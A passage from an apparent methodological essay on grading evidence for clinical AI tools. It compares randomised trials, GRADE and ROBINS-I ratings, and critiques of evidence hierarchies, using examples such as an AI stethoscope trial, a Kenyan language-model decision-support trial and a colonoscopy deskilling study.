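The contrast most likely arose because doctors use a stethoscope when a patient is breathless or has swollen ankles. Such patients more often have heart failure, and a doctor who suspects it will order the blood test with or without an algorithm. Low use probably mattered too. Even if every examination was on a different person, fewer than 2% of the registered patients had one, so a real benefit for those few would hardly show across a whole practice. The trial can't distinguish between a device that adds nothing and one that doctors rarely use. It does show health services that handing out the stethoscopes didn't increase detection of heart failure over a year.

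Without the comparison practices, 2.3 would have been the headline figure, with nothing to compare it with. Even with them, the company led its press release with 2.3, and the university's title referred to promise. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, traces earlier news reports about the stethoscope to a conference presentation months before the full paper came out. People promoting a product will pick the better number, but a trial at least puts the other one on record. An analyst with access to hospital data can try several comparison groups in private and publish the most flattering result. That is harder in a trial whose investigators registered the main comparison before they had any results.

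### Better notes, similar patients

Detecting heart failure does not in itself make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial that measured patient outcomes. It tested a language model that reads clinicians' notes and flags possible mistakes at 16 Kenyan clinics. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who deliver much of Kenya's primary care after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the model. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

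An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious warning and rated 918 of the warnings definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers with the tool also wrote better notes, and the experts more often approved of their diagnoses and treatment plans. Yet treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not.

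After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The raw figures showed a difference in the opposite direction, probably because the officers were unevenly spread over the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without. Randomising 103 people doesn't even out every difference, and the adjusted result depends on a model. That result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, so the trial didn't show an effect but didn't rule one out.

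An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), was more encouraging. It covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. All those who answered a survey said it helped them give better care, and 75% called the effect substantial. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of other patients, a difference well within chance. Some of the contrast with the randomised trial comes from the choice of outcome rather than the design, since the trial also found better notes. But the trial compared patients fairly, which gives a reason to doubt that fewer errors in the records meant fewer sick patients.

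Officers with the tool followed its most serious warnings fully in 19.5% of the reviewed cases and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. Comparing heeded with unheeded warnings would largely mean comparing careful clinicians with less careful ones.

### How many trials there are, and how good

Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, searched for randomised trials up to January 2026 and included 54. They classed 40 (74%) as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. The review includes neither TRICORDER nor the Kenyan trial.

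It is harder to say how many of the 54 trials measured patients' health. The reviewers counted 51 that reported at least one clinical outcome, but they included diagnostic accuracy and adherence to treatment, and they acknowledge that several positive results concern intermediate steps. In one Italian trial, for example, software raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Finding more growths should prevent some cancers, but this result does not show whether it did. An older review, summarised in *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (Zah, Grbic and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough idea of the proportion. Among its 86 trials, published up to the end of 2023, diagnostic performance was the main outcome in 54% and patients' behaviour or symptoms in 17%.

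The quality of the trials is mixed. Ceccarelli and colleagues rated 16 at low risk of bias, 26 as raising some concerns and 12 at high risk. Eleven of the 12 high-risk trials were positive, and the only negative trial was at low risk. One high-risk trial had among the most striking results, with 38% lower odds of death among 6,848 patients with pneumonia. No two of the 54 trials tested the same system in the same setting, so a tool that has been tested in a trial has usually been tested in only one.

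A defender of the ranking can accept all of this and reply that the alternatives are worse. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a 2026 review of ten studies, offers a little evidence for that reply. All six of its randomised trials raised some concerns about bias, while both of its non-randomised evaluations were at serious risk of bias, mainly from confounding and changes over time. This order matches the ranking, but two non-randomised studies is a very small sample, and the reviewers used a different checklist for each design.

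### The argument from incentives

The remaining argument is about developers' behaviour and would hold even if reviewers could judge observational studies perfectly. Few developers now run trials. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked up every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 2025 and could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial. Only 12 had posted results, and three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

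Abulibdeh and colleagues list misaligned financial incentives among the causes, along with a route to clearance that relies on a device's similarity to one already on the market. A vendor who can sell without a trial takes a risk by running one, since it may fail. The evidence for the newest software is no better. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, mapped 557 studies of medical AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and found that the studies relied mostly on public benchmarks, simulations, old data and small expert panels.

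A public rule that the top grade requires a randomised trial would give developers a reason to run one. A hospital's purchasing officer can check in a few minutes whether chance decided who got the tool. Judging whether an analyst adjusted for enough confounders requires a statistician, and the vendor can hire another who disagrees. The rule matters most if developers know it early, because a hospital can easily switch the tool on in half its wards before launch, but once every ward has it, no comparison group remains.

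Trials are also more practical than vendors sometimes suggest. The Kenyan investigators enrolled 9,691 patients in under three months, with the software already part of the clinics' record system. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a review whose search was updated in April 2026, includes 31 randomised trials from heart medicine alone. Software updates don't make trials much harder to run, though they may make the results outdated.

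The wording of the rule would need care. Requiring a "clinical trial" wouldn't be enough, because 17.9% of the 84 trials that Zah and colleagues reviewed had no comparison group. Requiring a "randomised trial" would be better, but a developer could satisfy that with 40 patients, two weeks of follow-up and a questionnaire. GRASP can penalise a failed trial more than a missing one, and the rule should avoid this. The FDA figures show that trials are rare without such a rule, but not that the rule would produce more of them or that small developers could afford to comply.

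Taj and colleagues want randomised trials that run at several centres, are large enough to detect a difference in deaths or organ failure, and state the expected mechanism in advance. Those conditions would exclude the 40-patient trial. But somebody would have to judge whether each trial met them, which would make the rule less simple and so easier to game.

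## The case for starting from study type and correcting for quality

Users of GRADE accept that somebody has to judge each study, but they start from its design. They rate randomised trials higher at first, then raise or lower each rating according to how good the evidence is. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, requires GRADE in its reviews and says more than 100 other organisations use it, including the World Health Organization. GRASP takes its order of study types from GRADE but leaves out the corrections for quality.

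### One rating for each outcome

GRADE users rate a body of evidence, meaning all the studies that measured a particular outcome. For the imagined sepsis alert, they might give separate ratings for deaths, days in hospital and unnecessary antibiotics. They rate their confidence in each estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low. One study can contribute to several ratings and measure some outcomes better than others. For example, a trial in which doctors know who has the alert may measure deaths well but "suspected sepsis" badly.

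Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from all other studies starts at low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to residual confounding, the differences between groups that remain after statistical adjustment. A non-randomised experiment therefore also starts at low, like an observational study. For example, the four-hospital trial that earned the Ottawa knee rule its A1 would start at low.

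The line between randomised and non-randomised studies isn't always easy to draw. Reeves, Deeks and colleagues (2024), in *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects*, count trials with improper methods of allocation as non-randomised. That would presumably include the Taiwanese heart trial, which used record numbers for allocation, but Taj and colleagues counted it as randomised. This choice changes the trial's starting level of evidence by two levels.

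### Five reasons to rate down

A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two. The first kind of problem is risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues sort the studies into low and high risk and see which group carries more weight in the combined result. If the high-risk studies do, raters normally lower the rating. If there is plenty of low-risk evidence, they compare the two groups. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, the low-risk trials found that patients left hospital 1.0 day sooner, while the high-risk trials found 4.4 days sooner, so the reviewers relied on the low-risk trials and didn't lower the rating. Reviewers of clinical AI rarely have that choice, because most tools have only one trial. If that trial switched its main outcome after registration, as the Taiwanese one did, they have to lower the rating.

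Inconsistency means that studies disagree and nobody can explain why. Suppose the sepsis alert cuts deaths by a fifth in one hospital and has no effect in another. If the second hospital's nurses already checked every patient hourly, raters can rate the two kinds of hospital separately. They lower the rating only if they can't find a convincing explanation. Looking for an explanation is a better way to handle the CHALICE head-injury studies than counting four against two.

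Indirectness means the studies' patients, tool, comparison or outcome differ from the ones in question. The Italian colonoscopy trial is indirect evidence about cancer because it measured precancerous growths. A trial run by enthusiastic specialists at a university hospital is indirect evidence about how a tool would perform in a rural clinic.

Imprecision usually shows up as a wide confidence interval. In the Kenyan trial of a language model, the interval for treatment failure ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. As a rough guide, Cochrane treats a relative reduction of more than 25% as appreciable, so this interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and no benefit.

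The last reason is publication bias, which raters usually have to infer. Guyatt and colleagues describe 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Raters should suspect publication bias when every study of an AI tool is small and paid for by its vendor.

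### Three reasons to rate up

Well-conducted non-randomised studies can gain a level if the effect is large. The usual threshold is a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5, and studies can gain two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2. Guyatt and colleagues cite modelling that suggests confounders are unlikely to produce effects of that size.

The frailty example shows why. A useless alert seemed to cut the risk of death to 0.83 times its usual level because 15% of the patients whose doctors acted on it were frail, against 25% of the rest. For frailty alone to make the risk appear to fall to 0.5 times its usual level, about 2% of the first group and 38% of the second would have to be frail, a difference that someone would probably notice.

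But gaps that wide do occur when doctors use a tool because they already suspect the disease. In TRICORDER, heart failure was detected 2.3 times as often among patients examined with the AI stethoscope, which is above the threshold. In the randomised comparison, the ratio was 0.94. A careful rater wouldn't have raised the rating, because doctors obviously choose whom to examine, but a careless one could have done so based on the size of the effect. Reeves and colleagues also point out that a small trial is enough to measure an effect that really is large.

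The second reason is a dose-response gradient. If deaths fell further on wards where nurses answered more of the alert's pages, that would support a real effect, unless those wards also had more nurses. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of coffee, which appeared to cause pancreatic cancer in proportion to how much people drank. Heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause.

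Cochrane lists a third reason, which applies when any plausible confounding would have hidden the effect. If doctors acted on the alert mainly for the sickest patients, and those patients still died less often than the others, the alert's true benefit is probably larger than it looks. *Core GRADE 4* includes only the first two.

### Starting at high with ROBINS-I

Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, the checklist for non-randomised studies, compare each study with an imaginary randomised trial of the same question and rate the study's risk of bias, including bias from confounding, as low, moderate, serious or critical. A reviewer who starts a study at a low evidence rating because of confounding, then lowers the rating again for confounding identified with ROBINS-I, counts the same fault twice. *GRADE Use in Evidence Syntheses Published in High-Impact-Factor Gynecology and Obstetrics Journals* warns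 that this can lower ratings too far.

The GRADE working group therefore allowed ROBINS-I users to start non-randomised studies at high certainty. *GRADE Guidelines*, which sets out this option, gives as another advantage that it puts trials and non-randomised studies on a common scale for risk of bias.

In practice, the change usually makes little difference. Cochrane says that non-randomised evidence should generally still lose two levels for confounding and selection, which brings it back to low. Raters who take off less must justify it in detail, and Cochrane knows of very few cases where a smaller deduction has been appropriate. Still, an exceptionally good study can now reach moderate without a large effect.

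The Core GRADE papers, a 2025 series meant to set out the essentials, keep the older starting point. Guyatt (2025) explains in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that 20 years of separate papers had left the guidance out of date and poorly organised. Guyatt and colleagues find ROBINS-I demanding and suggest simpler checklists for most users. They add that both routes should lead to the same final rating.

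That depends on reviewers following one route or the other, and many don't. *Use of Anticoagulation Therapy in Patients With Perioperative Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2022 review, used ROBINS-I but started observational data at low certainty, while *Effectiveness of outpatient financing reform from health savings accounts to pooling scheme*, from 2026, used it and started at high. *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies* calls the tool "widely misapplied". A second version, released in 2025, suggests a judgement based on the reviewer's answers. Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* says this should make assessments more reliable.

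### Features instead of labels

A starting level of low covers studies ranging from a rough before-after comparison to a careful study of 19 hospitals. Reeves and colleagues advise reviewers to ignore labels such as "cohort" when deciding which non-randomised studies to trust, because authors use them inconsistently, and they discourage even the word "observational". Their checklist has 32 items on what the investigators did, including how the groups were formed, how often they measured the outcome before and after the change, and which kinds of confounding the analysis could control for.

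"Cohort study" would be a defensible label for three studies of sepsis and deterioration alerts, but it would hide how differently they formed their comparison groups. In the TREWS study, the groups depended on whether clinicians confirmed the alert quickly. The COMPOSER study compared patients treated before and after the alert was introduced. Escobar and colleagues compared against both earlier periods and other hospitals. Their design can in principle cancel out any constant difference between hospitals, recorded or not, but not the effect of a new emergency team that arrives in the same month as the alert.

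Reeves and colleagues are also wary of evidence hierarchies, which they think came largely from research into the causes of disease. They would leave the weakest studies out of a review, even if nothing better exists, because a misleading estimate can do more harm than no estimate.

### A small trial and a large observational study

Suppose researchers have studied the imagined sepsis alert twice. The first study is an unblinded randomised trial with 200 septic patients in each group. Thirty die without the alert (15%) and 16 die with it (8%), so the relative risk of death is 0.53 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.95). The second is an observational study of 40,000 septic patients at 20 hospitals that introduced the alert on different dates. After careful adjustment, the relative risk is 0.85 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.91).

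| | Small trial | Large observational study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | Low |
| Risk of bias | No change, or down one | No change |
| Inconsistency | No change | No change |
| Indirectness | No change | No change |
| Imprecision | Down two | No change |
| Publication bias | No change | No change |
| Reasons to rate up | None | None |
| **Certainty about deaths** | **Low or very low** | **Low** |

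GRADE users penalise the trial heavily for imprecision, despite its statistically significant result, because it is too small. They compare its size with the optimal information size, the number of patients a trial would need to detect a modest effect. With a 15% death rate and a 20% relative reduction, that is about 4,100 patients, and this trial has 400. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page on which the series' developers answer questions, says that raters can take off two levels, and sometimes three, when a trial falls far short.

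With 30 deaths in the comparison group, a trial this small reaches significance only if 17 or fewer patients die in the alert group, a reduction of over 40%. If the alert really reduces deaths by 15%, a significant result must overstate its effect.

The lack of blinding is harder to judge. Knowing who had the alert can't bias how deaths are recorded, but it could change how doctors treat patients. Guyatt and colleagues would worry about this in a heart failure trial, where other effective treatments are available, and much less in multiple sclerosis, where no other treatment has affected mortality. Sepsis is more like heart failure. But an alert is meant to change treatment, so earlier antibiotics are part of its effect. Raters would have to decide whether doctors also gave the alert group extra care unrelated to the alert.

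The observational study incurs no penalties, but its rating can't rise because its estimate of 0.85 is far above the 0.5 threshold. Its narrow interval doesn't raise the rating either. Reeves and colleagues warn that the intervals of very large non-randomised studies understate the real uncertainty because they leave out confounding.

Ranking by type alone puts the trial first. Under GRASP, the alert would get an A1 from the trial, but an A2 from the observational study alone. Under GRADE, the two studies would rank equally, or the trial would rank lower. A ROBINS-I user who could show that the staggered introduction dealt with most of the confounding might even rate the observational study as moderate.

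A reviewer could also use both the trial and the observational study. Guyatt and colleagues turn to non-randomised studies when trials give only low or very low certainty, as here. In a survey by Cuello-Garcia, Morgan and colleagues (2018), *A scoping review and survey provides the rationale, perceptions, and preferences*, most experts said that in this situation they would show the two bodies of evidence in separate rows of a table, and only 3.6% would pool them. Pooling these two studies would give a figure very close to 0.85, because the observational study has 100 times as many patients.

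### The head start for trials

*Going from evidence to recommendations* (Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur, 2018), a philosophical critique of GRADE, argues that the higher starting level for trials isn't justified, because randomisation doesn't guarantee balanced groups. This is a weak objection to randomisation, since a trial's confidence interval already allows for chance imbalance.

Their next point is better. GRADE users raise the rating for a large effect only if no plausible confounders remain. A study that meets that condition, the argument goes, shouldn't also need a large effect, since a trial doesn't. The likely answer is that raters can rule out only the confounders they have thought of, and a large effect gives some protection against the rest.

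This keeps studies of modest effects at a low rating, however good they are. Mercuri and colleagues note that in a review of drugs to prevent further heart disease, only 2 of 21 studies had a relative risk below 0.5. AI alerts are unlikely to have larger effects. In the study by Escobar and colleagues, deaths were 16% lower. Defenders of GRADE can reply that modest effects are the ones confounding can imitate, as in the frailty example. That justifies caution, but not giving weak and strong studies the same rating.

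Cochrane's guidance is more lenient with flawed trials. A trial with one crucial flaw may lose only one level and end at moderate, above an excellent observational study of a modest effect, even though the flaw might be worse than any confounding left in the observational study. The starting levels set this ranking before anyone compares the two problems. ROBINS-I makes that comparison possible, but observational studies are still expected to lose two levels, which largely cancels the benefit.

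*Considerations of complexity in rating certainty of evidence in systematic reviews* (Montgomery, Movsisyan and colleagues, 2019) reports that public health researchers fear low ratings steer governments away from useful policies. In their field, trials of a new law or a national programme may be impossible. The worry applies less to most AI tools, because a hospital can randomise wards.

### Where the steps come from

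Mercuri and colleagues also object to the size of the steps. Inadequate blinding and suspected reporting bias can each lower the rating by one level, but nobody has shown that they weaken the evidence equally. They also call the thresholds for large effects arbitrary and point out that unknown confounders can hide an effect as well as inflate it. The modelling that Guyatt and colleagues cite is a partial answer. If confounders hid part of a large observed effect, the true effect would be even larger, so the threshold only has to guard against inflation.

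The steps for risk of bias have less support. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review that called a trial high-risk after a single bad checklist item, another that required two bad items for a cohort study, and a third that required three. They write about how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias: "We do not know the answer and are unlikely ever to know." They consider one or two items reasonable and ask reviewers to state and explain their choice. Explaining the threshold doesn't make it correct, but a reader who prefers another one can see whether the rating would change.

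### Judgement and disagreement

Two trained raters can therefore reach different answers from the same studies. Guyatt and colleagues cite studies that found low agreement between reviewers using RoB 2, the standard checklist for trials. Mercuri and colleagues conclude that GRADE doesn't deliver the promised consistency, and that anyone skilled enough to apply its criteria properly doesn't need them.

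GRADE's developers acknowledge that ratings involve judgement. On the Clarity Research page, a reviewer complains that GRADE rated a single trial with very few events too highly. The reply is that if a rating seems too high, the reviewer has misapplied GRADE, because ratings should reflect the raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts". It then suggests several ways to reach a lower rating. Another answer allows raters to lower a rating for imprecision once instead of twice if the overall result would otherwise seem too harsh.

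This admission concedes much of the criticism. If raters adjust the steps until the total matches their overall impression, the steps explain their judgement more than they produce it. The explanation is still useful. Cochrane prefers two people to rate independently and requires reviewers to justify each change, so a hospital that disagrees with a rating of "low" can find the step it disputes, which it couldn't do with an expert opinion given without reasons.

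Some opponents think even this much procedure does harm. More than 100 researchers belong to a network whose aims appear in LSHTM's *The DE-grading Epidemiology (DEEP) Network*, a page of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. They object that GRADE and ROBINS-I rank designs without regard to the topic and push subject experts aside. (AI systems that read medical literature now apply such rankings automatically: one described by Zhao, Gu and Fang (2026) in *Brain AI Scientist* scores psychiatric imaging papers partly by study design and evidence level.)

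The network also wants reviewers to triangulate, which means comparing studies whose biases differ. If a before-after study, a staggered roll-out and a small trial all found that a sepsis alert saved lives, their agreement would be more convincing than any one of them, because no single flaw could easily explain all three results. GRADE users may decide not to lower a rating when studies at high and low risk of bias agree, but agreement isn't among the reasons to raise one. That seems a real gap, though triangulation helps only if the biases differ, and the TREWS and COMPOSER studies could both overestimate the alert's benefit.

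The complaint about expertise is less persuasive. Reeves and colleagues already recommend that a review team include someone who knows the subject. The network goes further, saying that when an algorithm contradicts the experts' consensus, the algorithm is more likely to be wrong. That may be true for workplace chemicals and air pollution, which researchers can seldom study in trials. These topics feature heavily in the network's reading list. The argument is weaker for treatments, because trials have overturned practices that doctors had long accepted.

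## The case for matching the study to the question

People who grade a tool's impact mostly want to know whether it helps patients on average. A hospital about to buy a sepsis alert also needs to know whether it could occasionally harm someone, whether nurses will answer its pages, and whether it will work on the hospital's own wards. Some methodologists think no single ranking of study types suits all these questions. "There is no gold standard," writes the philosopher Cartwright (2007), who recommends whichever method can reliably provide the information needed, given what people can do and know at the time. Rawlins (2013), in *What Constitutes Credible Evidence*, argues that a method matters only if it is fit for purpose, and that hierarchies cannot replace judgement. Rawlins was the founding chair of NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to use.

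The arguments for this view rest on different premises, and some hold up much better than others.

### Questions that trials leave open

In 1993 the epidemiologist Richard Doll told a conference that observational methods "provide no useful means of assessing the value of a therapy". In *Why we need observational studies to evaluate the effectiveness of health care*, Black (1996) replied that trials can be unnecessary, inappropriate, impossible or inadequate, and that observational studies can provide evidence in those cases.

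Trials are unnecessary when an effect is dramatic, as with insulin in diabetes. Clinical AI is unlikely to have effects that large, so this exception will rarely apply to it.

Randomized trials can be inappropriate when the outcome is rare or decades away. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen went on sale in 1980 after trials in more than 3,000 patients, and the manufacturer withdrew it two years later after reports of serious side effects, including 61 deaths. Suppose the sepsis alert leads doctors to give unnecessary antibiotics, and one patient in 5,000 has a fatal allergic reaction. In a trial with 1,500 patients in the alert group, there is about a 74% chance that no such death would occur. If none did, the investigators could rule out only a risk above roughly 1 in 500.

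Black also thinks random allocation can weaken a treatment that depends on enthusiasm. Clinical audit, in which doctors review their own results, works best when the doctors feel it belongs to them, so a trial that imposes it may underestimate its potential benefit. Imposing an AI tool might reduce its benefit in the same way. But hospitals usually impose software on their staff, so a trial that does this is close to normal practice.

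The obstacles that make trials impossible include doctors' refusal to take part, ethical objections, lawsuits and the number of treatments. In 1991, most gynaecologists and urologists in one London region agreed that a trial of surgery for stress incontinence was needed, but none would join one because each was sure of their own technique. The number of treatments is the obstacle that applies most to clinical AI, since nobody is going to run a good trial of every AI device the FDA has cleared. Black concedes that larger, longer and more realistic trials could in theory overcome many of the problems, but thought in 1996 that they would cost too much. Electronic records have since cut that cost for software, as the Kenyan trial showed.

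Trials are inadequate when their patients or doctors are unusual. Only 4% of Americans who had operations to restore blood flow to the heart in the mid-1990s would have qualified for the trials of the 1970s. Black suggests that trials therefore show a treatment's minimum effect and observational studies show its maximum, so policymakers need both.

That last step doesn't follow. An observational study will understate a tool's benefit if doctors use the tool mainly on their sickest patients, and a small trial that reaches significance will usually overstate the benefit. The true effect can easily lie outside the range between the two estimates. Black's case for observational studies of rare and distant outcomes is much stronger and doesn't depend on this claim.

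### Intended and unintended effects

Vandenbroucke (2008), in *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science*, explains why observational studies may be more trustworthy about harms than about benefits. Doctors choose treatments according to how they expect patients to fare, as in the frailty example, and this biases comparisons of the intended benefit. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. But doctors can't choose treatments according to a harm they don't foresee. For example, a doctor giving ampicillin to someone who has never had a penicillin can't predict a rash, so routine records are a sound way to count rashes.

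The argument holds only if the harm is unrelated to the reason for using the tool. A surprise allergy meets this condition fairly well, but many plausible harms of a sepsis alert don't. For example, the alert's pages might draw nurses away from other patients. But the wards with the most pages also have the sickest patients, so more people would die there even if the pages did no harm.

Vandenbroucke anticipates this and does not endorse all observational research. Studies lie on a scale according to how haphazardly people came to be exposed. Genes are assigned almost at random, while vegetarians differ from other people in education, income and many other ways. For anything in between, Vandenbroucke would ask whether researchers can list the main confounders, measure them accurately and control for them. An unplanned server failure that silences the alert for a day would rank well on this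 scale because it happens regardless of how ill the patients are, whereas a doctor's decision to ignore a page would rank badly.

Vandenbroucke ranks randomised trials highest for studying the intended effects of treatment. For discovering and explaining something new, he reverses the whole order, which puts case reports at the top. For example, a nurse who notices that an AI tool's alert never fires for patients on dialysis has made a useful discovery without any comparison group.

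A more radical suggestion is that trials look reliable partly because researchers run them only on promising ideas. Suppose half of all tested treatments work, studies detect 80% of those that do, and 5% of useless ones look effective by chance. Then about 94% of positive results are true. If only one idea in 100,000 is right, as in some searches for disease genes, about one positive result in 6,000 is true, even if the studies are well run. Vandenbroucke argues that trials would look very unreliable if investigators used them to test such unlikely ideas.

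This explains only the part of the difference in reputation that is due to chance. If confounding made 30% of useless treatments look effective in observational studies, only 73% of positive results would be true even when half the treatments worked. Testing treatments that are more likely to work doesn't remove the bias, and Vandenbroucke accepts that trials can solve problems of confounding by indication that observational research can't.

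### From "it works somewhere" to "it will work for us"

Cartwright is more concerned with what an unbiased study proves than with which studies are biased. *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (Cartwright, 2011) sets out the logic of an ideal randomised trial. If two groups have different outcomes, something must have caused the difference. If the groups are alike in every relevant respect except the treatment, only the treatment can have caused it, so it worked for at least some participants.

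A randomised trial's conclusion follows from its premises, but it applies only to the people in the trial. Cartwright (2009), in *What are randomised controlled trials good for?*, shows why it may not hold elsewhere. The result is an average effect across different kinds of patients and settings, each weighted by its share of the trial. A treatment can therefore show a benefit on average even if it causes harm in some settings.

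Suppose a trial of the sepsis alert covers two kinds of ward. On some, nurses check patients every eight hours, and the alert catches cases they would have missed. On the others, nurses already check hourly, and the alert mostly interrupts them.

| | Eight-hourly checks | Hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without the alert | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Deaths with the alert | 11.0% | 10.5% |
| Share of patients in the trial | 70% | 30% |
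| Share of patients at the buyer's hospital | 5% | 95% |

In the trial, the alert cuts deaths from 13.5% to about 10.9%. At the buyer's hospital, it has the same effects on each kind of ward but raises deaths overall by about 0.3 percentage points. It would do net harm at any hospital where fewer than one in nine patients are on a ward with eight-hourly checks.

Cartwright finds it hard to follow the usual advice to apply a trial's result only in similar settings, because people run trials when they don't know which factors matter. Understanding why a treatment works is a better basis for applying the result elsewhere. The Heimlich manoeuvre, for example, clears blocked airways in almost anyone because human bodies share the relevant structure. Even with that understanding, the buyer needs to know that the other conditions the treatment depends on are present and that nothing will overwhelm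 the effect. A sepsis alert depends on a nurse who is free to answer it, a doctor who will act and a delay worth shortening, and hospitals vary in all three.

This is the strongest argument against treating a top grade as a recommendation, but it doesn't favour observational studies. An observational study at another hospital also shows, at most, that the alert worked somewhere, and with less certainty. Cartwright agrees that a trial suits the first step and says only that it is no better than other studies for the second. In *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, the statistician Senn (2018) responds similarly to a later paper by Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton. He objects to several of their criticisms of randomisation but much prefers their discussion of whether results generalise.

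### Should anyone use a hierarchy?

Stegenga (2013) argues in *Down with the Hierarchies* that evidence hierarchies, including GRADE, should be abandoned altogether. One argument is that hierarchies rank types of study, while doctors have to use particular studies. An ideal trial may be better than an ideal cohort study, but doctors can't infer from this that a particular trial is better than a particular cohort study. Another is that different claims, especially claims about harm, need different hierarchies.

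Stegenga's example of a poor trial is RECORD, which the manufacturer of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone ran after smaller trials had raised fears about heart attacks. The investigators counted every hospital stay and death from any cardiovascular cause. Many of these had nothing to do with the drug, and including them made any relative difference between the groups look smaller. The patients were also healthier than similar patients usually are, with about 40% of the expected rate of heart attacks, which left fewer events in which a harm could show. Choices like these can make a trial falsely reassuring about safety, even with perfect randomisation.

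The argument from particular studies is effective against GRASP but weaker against a cautious hierarchy. Stegenga defines the view under criticism as the claim that higher-ranked methods are more reliable, other things being equal. An excellent cohort study can be more reliable than a poor trial without refuting that claim, because the two studies differ in quality as well as design.

GRADE's users consider those other properties, but Stegenga objects that its fixed starting levels and steps limit how much each one can count. A checklist with two dozen items could give each item the weight it deserves. Stegenga adds that anyone who ranks studies by several properties has already abandoned a hierarchy of study types.

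That may be right about the word, but GRADE's users lose nothing by accepting it. The 24-item score proposed as a replacement has its own weaknesses. Somebody has to choose the weights, and a study with one fatal flaw can still score well if its other 23 answers are good. Stegenga acknowledges that such scores have problems and that the alternatives to hierarchies are still undeveloped.

In *Two Dogmas of Evidence Hierarchies*, Blunt rejects two assumptions behind every hierarchy: that people can appraise evidence in isolation, and that decisions based on the strongest evidence are the most likely to be good. A hospital would be making the second assumption if its problem was missed sepsis but it chose an alert because an excellent trial showed that the alert saved nurses' time.

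### Five questions about one alert

Petticrew and Roberts (2003) suggested replacing the single hierarchy with a matrix that has research questions along one side and types of study along the other. According to *'Good' evidence for improved policy making*, which cites them, the hierarchy was developed to judge whether interventions work and can't address matters such as affordability or public acceptability. A simplified matrix for the imagined sepsis alert might look like the following table.

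| Question | Best study | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does it help on average? | Randomised trial that counts deaths | The result may not hold elsewhere |
| Does it cause rare harm? | Incident reports, followed by an observational study of many hospitals | Sicker patients set off more alerts |
| Will staff use it? | Logs of answered pages, with interviews about the unanswered ones | Staff may act differently once the novelty wears off |
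| Does it work here? | A silent run on local patients, then a switch-on ward by ward in random order | One hospital may have too few deaths to measure |
| Is it fair across groups? | Accuracy by group in large sets of records, with trial results by group | Records may miss sepsis more often in some groups |

The last question matters because a good overall result can hide a poor one in a smaller group. An alert that catches 60% of sepsis cases could be catching 62% in most patients and 45% in a group that makes up a tenth of the cases. Large sets of records can reveal this gap, but they can't show whether the group also benefits less. A trial would struggle to show that too. If the interval for 1,500 patients per arm is ±2.3 percentage points, the interval for the 150 in the smaller group is about ±7.4 points. If doctors often miss sepsis in that group, records will also overstate the alert's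 accuracy there, because the missed cases don't count against it.

Randomisation appears in three of the five rows, so the table is not an argument against trials. Designs are also still ranked within each row. For average benefit, even Vandenbroucke puts the randomised trial first, and Black would use one whenever it is appropriate, practical and ethical. But under the matching view, the answer in the first row cannot substitute for answers in the other four. A hospital learns nothing about rare harms or fairness from an A1, and may not learn whether the alert works on its own wards.

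### The Polish endoscopists

An observational study revealed one possible harm of clinical AI. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Many trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas when AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied how doctors performed without the AI once they were used to having it.

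Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021, in a trial that switched it on or off by date. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from about three months before with 648 done without the software in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations with the software. The same 19 doctors did all the colonoscopies, and each had already done more than 2,000. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

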